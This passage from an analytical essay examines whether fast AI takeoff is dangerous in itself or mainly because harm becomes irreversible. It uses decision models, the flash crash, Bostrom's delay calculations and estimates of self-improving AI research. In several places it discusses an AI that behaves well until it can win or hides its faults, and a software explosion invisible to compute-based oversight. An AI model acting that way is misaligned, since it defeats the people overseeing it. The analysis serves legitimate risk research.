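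0.8 × (10 − 1) − 0.2 × (30 + 1) = 1

which is worse than acting at once. This is a problem for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument. If the only real test of a superintelligence is to run one that could win, a pause is worth having only if researchers use it to learn in some other way. A pause also achieves less if a rival builds the system in the meantime. And delay has irreversible costs of its own, such as the deaths of patients whom a better medicine would have saved. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, in which case waiting could be the mistake that people can't undo.

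Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), apply this kind of reasoning to a technology that can spread through many parts of the economy. They assume that people learn about its dangers over time, but that if a disaster comes, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, and usually to speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more would be at risk in every industry that couldn't switch back. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage.

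In the basic model, each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. This assumption is reasonable if the technology's faults show up at random, but much less so for an AI that would behave well until it could win.

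## Does speed add danger of its own?

In the power-grid example, whether the government should hand the grid to an AI now or wait a year depended on whether it could switch back, not on speed. Someone who thinks speed is dangerous in itself would object that the example ignores what goes wrong when people have to hurry. Fast events are often hard to undo as well, so it helps to look at cases that are fast or irreversible, but not both.

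| | People can undo most of it | People can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 | A nuclear missile launched by mistake |
| Slow | The thinning of the ozone layer | The extinction of the passenger pigeon |

### Four cases

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. In the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., the Dow Jones index of large companies lost another 573 points, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010) told a Senate subcommittee about one share that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again. She chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share trading.

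After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the total as 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Nobody could yet explain the crash. Two weeks later Schapiro had only working hypotheses, and the final report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out at the end of September. The exchanges could cancel the trades without an explanation because they had records of them and rules that allowed them to cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices.

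The exchanges reversed only some of the trades. If a share last traded at $40 before 2:40, they cancelled a sale at $15 but let a sale at $17 stand, because $17 is 57.5% below $40 and the cut-off was 60%. The seller at $17 lost $23 a share, even if the price was back near $40 within minutes. According to the SEC, the handling of the cut-off also added to investors' confusion.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and nobody can call it back. A bomber on the same mission takes hours, and its crew can turn back if the order proves to be a mistake. The bomber is slower and easier to recall, so this comparison can't show which difference matters. A better test would be a missile with a reliable self-destruct signal, which would be as fast as the ordinary missile and nearly as safe as the bomber, provided someone discovered the mistake within half an hour.

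The slow cases are simpler. Chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans thinned the ozone layer for decades, until governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The treaty came 13 years after scientists first warned of the danger, a delay that would be far too long in most of the fast takeoffs people worry about. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the nineteenth century. Hunters had decades to stop killing them, but the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Gradual disempowerment would resemble this case, because there would be plenty of time to act but those who could act would be largely unwilling to.

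Permanent losses can happen slowly, as with the pigeon, and some fast events, such as the flash crash, don't cause them. We can't tell from four hand-picked cases whether speed makes permanent losses more likely.

### What haste does

One reason to fear speed itself is that it leaves no room for trial and error. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, developers in a fast takeoff would have to develop all the alignment theory blindly and have it ready as soon as the AI exists. Their first attempt would then be more likely to have a serious fault, whether or not they could switch the AI off.

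Speed also turns small leads into large ones. In Cotra's example, a six-month lead amounts to 50 years of progress. Such a lead could let one company or country dominate the others even if its AI did exactly what it was told.

Finally, speed pushes decisions onto machines. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describe how an automatic system stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds at 2:45:28, after which its price rebounded. No committee could have decided on that pause in time. The agencies were also investigating whether automatic sell orders had set off a chain reaction in some shares. Investors place such orders to limit their losses, but in a fast-falling market the orders can go through at almost any price. A government facing rivals whose AI systems act within seconds might similarly let its own systems decide,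 even if its officials would much rather decide themselves. (The five-second pause suggests that this can help as well as harm.)

People who think speed matters only because it removes chances to turn back can accept all of this. They would ask whether the result would still be a catastrophe if people could undo it. A faulty system that its developers can switch off and repair is a failed test, however quickly they built it. A 50-year lead is frightening mainly because its holder could use it to stay in power permanently. An automated sale at a penny does little damage if the exchange cancels it that evening.

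This reply is true by definition if all past suffering counts as irreversible. For example, if a million people lose their jobs in one year instead of over twenty, they will have a harder time finding new ones, and nobody can give them back the months they spend looking. The claim about irreversibility is substantive only if it concerns large and lasting losses, and then its defenders have to admit that speed can cause a lot of temporary harm by itself.

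### The chance of noticing in time

The power-grid example can include speed if we add one number, *q*, the chance that people notice the harm while they can still undo it. If they do, the loss is 3, and if they don't, it is 30. With the other figures unchanged, the expected value of acting now is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × [3q + 30(1 − q)] = 8 + 0.2 × (27q − 30)

Acting now is worth 7.4 if people are certain to notice in time, 4.7 if they have an even chance, and 2 if they never do. Waiting a year is worth 7.2, so acting now is better only if *q*, the chance that people notice in time, is above about 0.96.

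Speed affects the decision through *q*. Suppose that people take anywhere from 0 to 100 days to notice a fault and switch back, with every length equally likely. If the harm becomes permanent after 98 days, *q* is 0.98 and acting now is slightly better for the government than waiting. If events move twice as fast, the harm becomes permanent after 49 days, *q* falls to 0.49, and acting now is worth about 4.6, much less than waiting. But if the people responding also become twice as fast, *q* returns to 0.98.

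These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold changes with them. If the year's delay caused a loss of 3 instead of 1, acting now would be better whenever *q* was above about 0.67. If the permanent loss were 300 instead of 30, *q* would have to exceed about 0.997.

The model also assumes that waiting a year reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and that no rival acts in the meantime. It leaves out the possibility that an AI hides its faults, which could keep *q* low at any speed. Most importantly for this dispute, it fixes the chance of failure at 20%. If haste makes faults more likely, speed adds danger independently of *q*.

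We can work out how much. Suppose that rushing doubles the chance of failure to 40%. If people can always switch back, the value of acting now falls from 7.4 to

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8

which is a drop of 2.6. If they can never switch back, it falls from 2 to

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6

which is a drop of 8. Speed therefore adds some danger of its own, but the same haste costs about three times as much when people can't turn back.

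### Whether a slower takeoff is safer

A slower takeoff should raise *q* because people have longer to notice a problem, but it may also make them less likely to look for one. Suppose some researchers at a company warn that its new model might already be hiding its intentions. The managers release the model anyway, arguing that progress has always been gradual, that no earlier model did anything catastrophic, and that smaller failures would surely come first. If the researchers were right, the managers' belief in a slow takeoff helped cause the disaster that followed.

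A sudden threshold can attract more care. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. People are less likely to do such a calculation for a step that looks much like the previous one, but small risks add up. In the grid example with *q* at 0.96, each decision to act has a 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8% chance of causing permanent harm. Across 100 such independent decisions, the chance of causing permanent harm at least once is about 55%.

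A slow takeoff may also involve more competitors. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, one actor would have complete control over a fast takeoff, so a sensible actor could do everything right without first persuading a government. A slow takeoff would offer many opportunities to influence events, but nobody would be in overall charge. This is a reason to prefer a fast takeoff only for people who trust whoever would control it.

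When there are many competitors, caution by one may achieve little. On the day of the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply. Some critics thought this drained buyers from the market because orders went to exchanges still trading automatically. Others thought it attracted buyers, and Schapiro had not settled the question when she testified. Similarly, if one AI company pauses on its own, the work could move to its rivals.

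Even a pause that everyone observes may make the later takeoff faster. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends. This overhang of unused computing power or know-how would also leave people with less experience of living with weaker systems.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses this worry to argue for starting early. The post reconstructs the reasoning behind a view that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expressed in an essay, though its two writers have no connection with OpenAI and don't fully accept the argument. They grant that a late, slow takeoff would be best if people could choose it, but they think an early takeoff is more likely to be slow, because there is less unused computing power and only a few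 companies have to coordinate. They also expect time during the takeoff to be more useful than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly and use each generation to help align the next, while governments can respond to systems that people are already using.

The value of pausing now therefore depends heavily on how much more a month during takeoff is worth than a month today. Two commenters on the post give estimates, neither based on measurement. One guesses that a six-month pause now would leave about three fewer months during takeoff, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. On that guess, the pause does more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. The other thinks it is worth ten months today for alignment research, which would make the three lost months worth 30 of today's.

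Another objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter who raises it compares two possible worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and the chance of survival is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, companies should speed up, because doing so raises the average chance of survival from 3% to 25%. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the guess that speeding up would make survival ten times as likely in the second world.

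The post's assumptions about coordination are also out of date. It describes the leading laboratories as a handful of Western companies, but Chinese companies have since released strong models. The argument for starting early is now more useful as a warning against badly designed pauses than as a reason to hurry. A pause that also limited the production of advanced chips would leave less of an overhang, and one commenter thinks chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software because their supply chain is fragile.

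### Deaths during a delay

Waiting can also do permanent harm. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which is some 62 million a year, and that an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that success would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy whenever

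(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This compares an immediate launch with never launching at all. If safety research steadily lowers the risk, a delay may be better than either. But someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, so in Bostrom's model waiting pays only while the risk falls by roughly that much. Under his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50%. At a starting risk of 5%, there should be no delay.

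Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers can build human-level AI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to speed up their own work, so a month of pause would improve safety more than it would today. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. If medical progress from a source other than AI sharply reduced deaths, there would be less reason to hurry.

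Bostrom acknowledges that his argument covers only people alive now, and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises him for leaving future generations to later work and for assuming that people care mostly about the length and quality of their own lives. Haggstrom thinks most people would reject a large risk of dying in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

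Bostrom's model also doesn't distinguish between recoverable and irreversible loss of life. In a footnote, he allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die, so a 20% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Over a few generations, humanity could recover from losing a fifth of its people, but it could never recover from extinction.

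Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) reached a very different conclusion by counting future people. It argued that each year of delay in developing advanced technology loses an enormous amount of value, but that standard utilitarians should still maximise safety instead of speed. As a rough illustration, if a good future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion.

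*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that nobody can predict the effects of today's policies over such a long time, and that people rightly refuse to accept devastating losses now for benefits over the next billion years. This is a fair objection to detailed claims about the distant future, but it is weaker against the claim about extinction, because we know without any forecast that an extinct species has no descendants. But if a pause barely changes the chance of extinction, people will die while waiting and very little will be gained.

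### What evidence would separate the two positions

To separate the two positions, researchers would need cases in which speed changes but people's ability to undo the result doesn't. Software companies could supply some, because many can return to an earlier version if an update fails, and they release updates at different speeds. If fast releases that can be reversed cause more lasting harm than slow ones, speed has some effect of its own. Otherwise, it matters mainly through *q*.

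Financial markets offer a similar test. After the flash crash, the exchanges proposed to pause trading for five minutes in any large company's shares if their price moved by more than 10% within five minutes. This slows the market without changing which trades the exchanges can cancel afterwards. If pauses prevent lasting losses even where the exchanges would have cancelled the bad trades anyway, that would be some evidence that speed matters in itself.

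For AI, the most useful record would show what share of harmful incidents people caught while they could still undo the damage, and whether that share falls as new models arrive faster. If the share stays steady because monitoring also speeds up, faster progress is less worrying. The record should also show whether hurried releases fail more often. A separate comparison could test whether speed turns small leads into large ones, by tracking whether the second-placed company falls further behind in capability while staying the same number of months behind.

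We would learn little from any of this about the first critical try, because an AI that behaved well until it could win might show no bad behavior beforehand, whether takeoff was fast or slow.

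## Rapid transition through automated AI research

The most discussed route to a rapid transition is Good's loop, in which AI takes over AI research. First, AI becomes able to do the work of the researchers and engineers at an AI company. The company then runs many copies of it on the computers it already owns. The copies find better training methods and ways to run a model with less computing power, so the next AI is more capable and the same computers can run more copies of it. These copies then make the next improvement. The loop doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or any new chips.

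The workforce could be very large because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that a company with enough computers to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expect the number to reach many millions within a few years, because the computing power needed to train a model grows faster than the power needed to run it. By the usual rule, a model trained with 100 times the computing power needs only about ten times as much to run.

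The first AI that can do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson think this stage would be short because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling quickly.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops. For each loop, the table gives the paper's estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI runs that loop and the loops listed above it. The estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The last column is an inference from what each loop needs.

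| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% | Few outside the company |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to make the new chips in quantity | About 75% | New chip designs and refitted factories |
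| Chip production | Runs the robots that mine materials and build and operate chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 90% | Construction sites, and rising demand for power and materials |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because all of it happens on computers and AI companies have direct access to their own data and working methods. Chip design also happens largely on computers, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. Chip production needs capable robots, which have been slow to develop.

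The software loop is the most likely to produce a hard takeoff in nearly every sense of the term, because it has the shortest delays and gives the least warning. A company could go through it without buying a chip or constructing a building. Governments that watch chip sales or the size of training runs would see nothing unusual, and Eth and Davidson warn that measures based on computing power would soon be out of date. World output, the basis of Christiano's test, might hardly change. In contrast, the chip production loop would be difficult to hide from anyone with satellite photographs or trade statistics.

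The loops also differ in who would gain power. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would probably happen first in the United States and concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it required factories and robots as well, China and the Gulf states might play a large part. So the takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind, in which one project escapes everyone else's control, is much more plausible if software improvements alone are enough to drive it.

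If software isn't enough, the other two loops could still carry AI a long way, only more slowly and in plainer view.

### When each step comes faster than the last

Automating AI research guarantees a feedback loop but not an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson show why with a simple model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes a quarter less time than the one before, and in the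 model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

A single number, *r*, captures the difference. It is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles, with hardware fixed and AI doing all the research. (An improvement in ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.) If *S* is the level of software and *E* is all the effort spent on it so far, then, leaving out constants,

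S = E^r, so E = S^(1/r)

Each time *S* doubles, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But twice as many AIs are now doing the work, so

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Each doubling takes | Doublings in days, if the first takes 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 30, 21, 15, 11 |
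| 1 | As long as the last | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 30, 60, 120, 240 |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In Yudkowsky's half-serious 2001 calculation, each doubling took half as long as the one before, which happens only if new doublings never get harder.

A loop that is slowing down can still produce fast progress for a while. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software doubles five times in the first 300 days and becomes about 30 times better. Eth and Davidson think this pace is roughly equal to today's from software, hardware and spending combined, but the progress would come from AI that could already do all the research.

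The formula also assumes that ten researchers get as much done in a month as one does in ten months, which is rarely true of people and may not be true of AIs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drop this assumption. Their version multiplies the exponent by a number that comes to about 0.3 on their median assumptions:

2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

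At *r* = 2, each doubling then takes 0.90 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. At *r* = 0.5, it takes 1.23 times as long instead of twice. Progress still speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but much more gradually.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The best data are for image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI found a median of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get about 4 by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers, but they caution against relying heavily on this estimate.

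They conclude that *r* is probably between 1 and 4 today, and between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware is fixed and nobody intervenes.

Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
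| Up, because more efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Down, because computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Down, because researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is just above 1, and it depends heavily on the adjustments. The first adjustment doubles *r*, based partly on small machine-learning experiments. Without that doubling, *r* would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and estimate a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

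They also simulate how far a software explosion would go. They assume that when AI takes over the research, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would advance in one year by at least as much as it recently has in three, and about a 20% chance that it would advance by at least ten years' worth. They don't expect thirty years' worth in one year without a new approach to AI. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, so even three years' worth of progress would be a large step from AI that already matched human researchers.

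Estimates of how far software can improve before reaching its limits are mostly guesswork. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors agreed that this distance is far more uncertain than the paper's simulations reflect, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would presumably also make early fizzles more likely.

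### Computers, training runs and people

The most serious objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computers. Software improved quickly over the past decade while computing power was also growing very fast, so much of the improvement may have come from the added computing power. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold but the number of computers stayed the same, most researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

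Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A very large workforce could also check each design for errors beforehand and stop failing runs early. But if the best model is enormous, researchers may no longer learn much from experiments on small ones, and Eth and Davidson admit that the question is open.

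Davidson and Houlden's model already allows for much of this. They imagine replacing every researcher with 30 AIs that each think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking. With computing power fixed, a simple version of the model gives only about a 15-fold speedup in research. But it assumes more thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments. If some experiments are indispensable, research stops speeding up once the computers are fully used, however many AIs are thinking.

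Training takes time too. If each new model needs a two-month training run, no workforce can produce more than six in a year by running them one after another. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If every run takes 0.9 times as long as the last, an unlimited number of runs fits into

2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 months

and if every run takes 0.75 times as long, it fits into eight months. On this account retraining delays an explosion without preventing it, but the gains that go into shorter runs can't also go into better models. Davidson has estimated that retraining would make the time from automated research to strongly superhuman AI between one and three times as long.

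Another objection is that some tasks resist automation and would hold up the whole job, as waiting for test results did in the example of the 100-day alignment project. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

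The usual reply is that people can concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do, and that the constraint disappears once AI can do everything. That is true by definition, but it doesn't tell us when full automation will come, and the last few tasks could take years to automate. Removing people also raises a safety problem, because human review, though slow, is one of the few points where a person might notice something is wrong. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a professor's prediction that once people become the bottleneck, companies will do all they can to remove them.

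Diminishing returns are already part of *r*, but *r* itself must eventually fall, because hardware limits what any software can do. The disagreement is about how soon. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above the level of human researchers. By one common estimate, a person learns a profession with roughly 10^24 computing operations, while Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28 to train the first AI that automates research. Learning as efficiently as people would alone be a ten-thousandfold improvement for AI. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, though, *r* falls below 1 after training efficiency improves by a few factors of ten, and progress then slows.

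### Tests that intelligence cannot shorten

Some facts can be established only by waiting. A drug trial, for example, lasts as long as the disease takes to respond, however clever the researchers are. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses simulations to estimate how much such waiting would limit a superintelligence. Luuk works in drug research at Pfizer, where most promising ideas fail and each failure takes time.

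In the simulations, an agent faces 100 possible discoveries and, usually, a larger number of worthless hypotheses. It can test some of the discoveries only after making others. Its intelligence is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. This chance is 10% for an ordinary agent and 90% for a superintelligent one. Intelligence affects which hypothesis the agent tests but not how long the test takes. Luuk ran each combination of five intelligence levels and six scenarios 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

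If *f* is the share of hypotheses that would pay off, the superintelligent agent should find the next good one faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1f) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9f)

This is 1 when every hypothesis is good and approaches 9 when almost none are. The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries it could.

| Scenario | Time per test | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
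|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no worthless hypotheses added | 1 | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, three worthless hypotheses for each real one | 1 | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital research from little knowledge | 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with ten approval points | 1 | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical research from little knowledge | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with ten approval points | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

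Luuk calls the result a "fast-takeoff dilemma". The speed-up rises from 1.8 in the first row to 7.5 in the second because the ordinary agent wastes time on worthless hypotheses, not because the superintelligent agent is any quicker. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is difficult, and in the physical world a difficult search requires many slow tests. The superintelligent agent has its largest advantage, nearly ninefold, in the physical scenario, but still takes over 90 times as long there as in the digital one.

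The ceiling of nine is just 90% divided by 10%, so it is less of a discovery than it appears. The speed-up in physical research reached 82 against an agent that picks the best hypothesis less than 0.1% of the time. Luuk also keeps the length of a test fixed, which rules out an AI that invents a faster test or learns several things from the same one. He acknowledges that better instruments could have this effect, but argues that people would first have to build and check them.

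Luuk concedes that purely digital work can be an exception to his argument, because the tests run at the speed of computers. This is the argument's most important limitation for automated AI research, since the software loop is largely digital, although a long training run is also a slow test. His argument is therefore much stronger against the chip loops and against the idea that a new superintelligence would master biology or nanotechnology within days. A fast software explosion could produce a superintelligence that still has to wait for laboratory results.

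The approval points, which represent rules such as a second signature or a mandatory waiting period, affect how much time people have to react. In digital research, they make the superintelligent agent nearly five times slower but the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower. The superintelligent agent slows down more because it wastes little time elsewhere, so waiting for approval takes up most of its time. Such delays help only if the agent can't get around them, which is an assumption built into the simulation.

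### What AI contributes to research in 2026

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) points out that public tests can show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up AI development. In one such test, CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper is much easier than deciding what to study.

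In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its own AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. These figures are self-reported, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only

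1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. This is a rough comparison, since a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. It does suggest that the index could rise a long way before the pace doubles, and that the pace could then change quickly. At 50% the same sum gives 2, and at 90% it gives 10.

AI has done less well in outside tests. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit the view that AI's ability to carry out research has improved faster than its ability to produce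 research that experts accept.

METR tried a narrower task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each further 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that didn't work. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already improved 78 times, and the models made only small contributions. Starting so late made the task hard, but an AI that takes over research in a mature field will face the same difficulty, because people will already have made the easy improvements.

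*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, addresses the loop as a whole. It distinguishes feedback, which AI research has had for years, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone is enough to accelerate progress, without any growth in human labour or computing power. The paper derives a separate condition for such acceleration in each of several simple models, whereas some writers treat full automation of AI research as enough. Two of its authors say in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether the rapid progress of the past five years is about to speed up, because that affects how dangerous they should expect future systems to be.

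Researchers are divided. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The sample probably overstates the concern, because only 25 of 182 people agreed to take part, and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on intelligence explosions. The interviews also predate the 2026 results.

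Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems for internal use. The most common reasons were that a public release would help competitors and that serving customers takes computing power the company could use for research. Others thought that companies would have to release their models to satisfy investors. If the seventeen are right, the public will learn about the loop mainly from what the companies choose to publish, however likely an explosion is.

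### How to tell whether the loop sustains itself

A rising share of automated work wouldn't settle the question, because at *r* = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last even when AI does all of the research. Fast progress wouldn't settle it either while companies keep buying computers and hiring staff, because the extra computers and staff could be causing it.

In the most direct test, a company would give its AI systems a fixed number of computers and a fixed human team, then record how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. If the intervals keep shrinking, the loop is sustaining itself. The company would also need to record how much AI work went into each doubling, so that outsiders could estimate *r* directly instead of relying on an estimate from image recognition. Contests such as the speedrun already measure progress towards a fixed target, and could serve as a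 small-scale version of this test.

The test would have to run for several doublings, because handing research over to AI can produce a single jump in speed that doesn't last. Suppose efficiency doubles every 180 days before the handover, and the next three doublings take 30, 41 and 55 days. Progress is far faster than before, but it is already slowing. Doubling times of 30, 27 and 24 days would mean it is still accelerating.

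Eth and Davidson want companies to measure their software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders. The timing of those reports would matter. At *r* = 2, with a first doubling of 30 days, the simple formula reaches infinity after about 102 days. Real limits would slow progress before then, but on that schedule an outsider who received the first quarterly report on day 90 would have about 12 days left. With Davidson and Houlden's gentler version of the formula, they would have about seven months.

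## Rapid transitions that need no self-improvement

An abrupt transition doesn't have to begin with AI doing AI research, so it might surprise governments even if companies report every doubling of software efficiency honestly and on time. People might find a much better method themselves, lift a restriction on training, or deploy existing systems all at once. A small group might also use AI to seize power before the technology has changed much else.

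### Computers waiting for a better method

The usual example of an overhang, or stock of unused inputs, is computing power. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that about 10,000 chips trained GPT-4 but that eight can probably run it. On those figures, the machines that trained the model could run

10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 copies

If researchers find a way to run an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the same machines can run 12,500 copies instead of 1,250 as soon as someone installs the new software. If each copy does one person's work, the company has gained 11,250 workers without buying any chips, and any rival that learns the method can do the same.

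Ten times as many copies won't necessarily get ten times as much done, because some work has to wait for test results. The copies are also no more capable than before. A method that saved computing power in training could produce a more capable model, but training that model would take months.

A tenfold saving would be large but not wildly out of line with recent progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes

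ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

so by Grace's measure it would be a jump of about two years. (The cost of running a model may fall at a different rate.) A ten-year jump would need a saving of 3^10, or about 59,000 times.

Governments can count chips, so they could estimate the size of such a jump beforehand, but they couldn't predict when it would happen. While only one company knows the method, it can undo the change by switching off the extra copies. It would lose that option if the method were published or stolen, as it would with model weights.

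### When a pause ends

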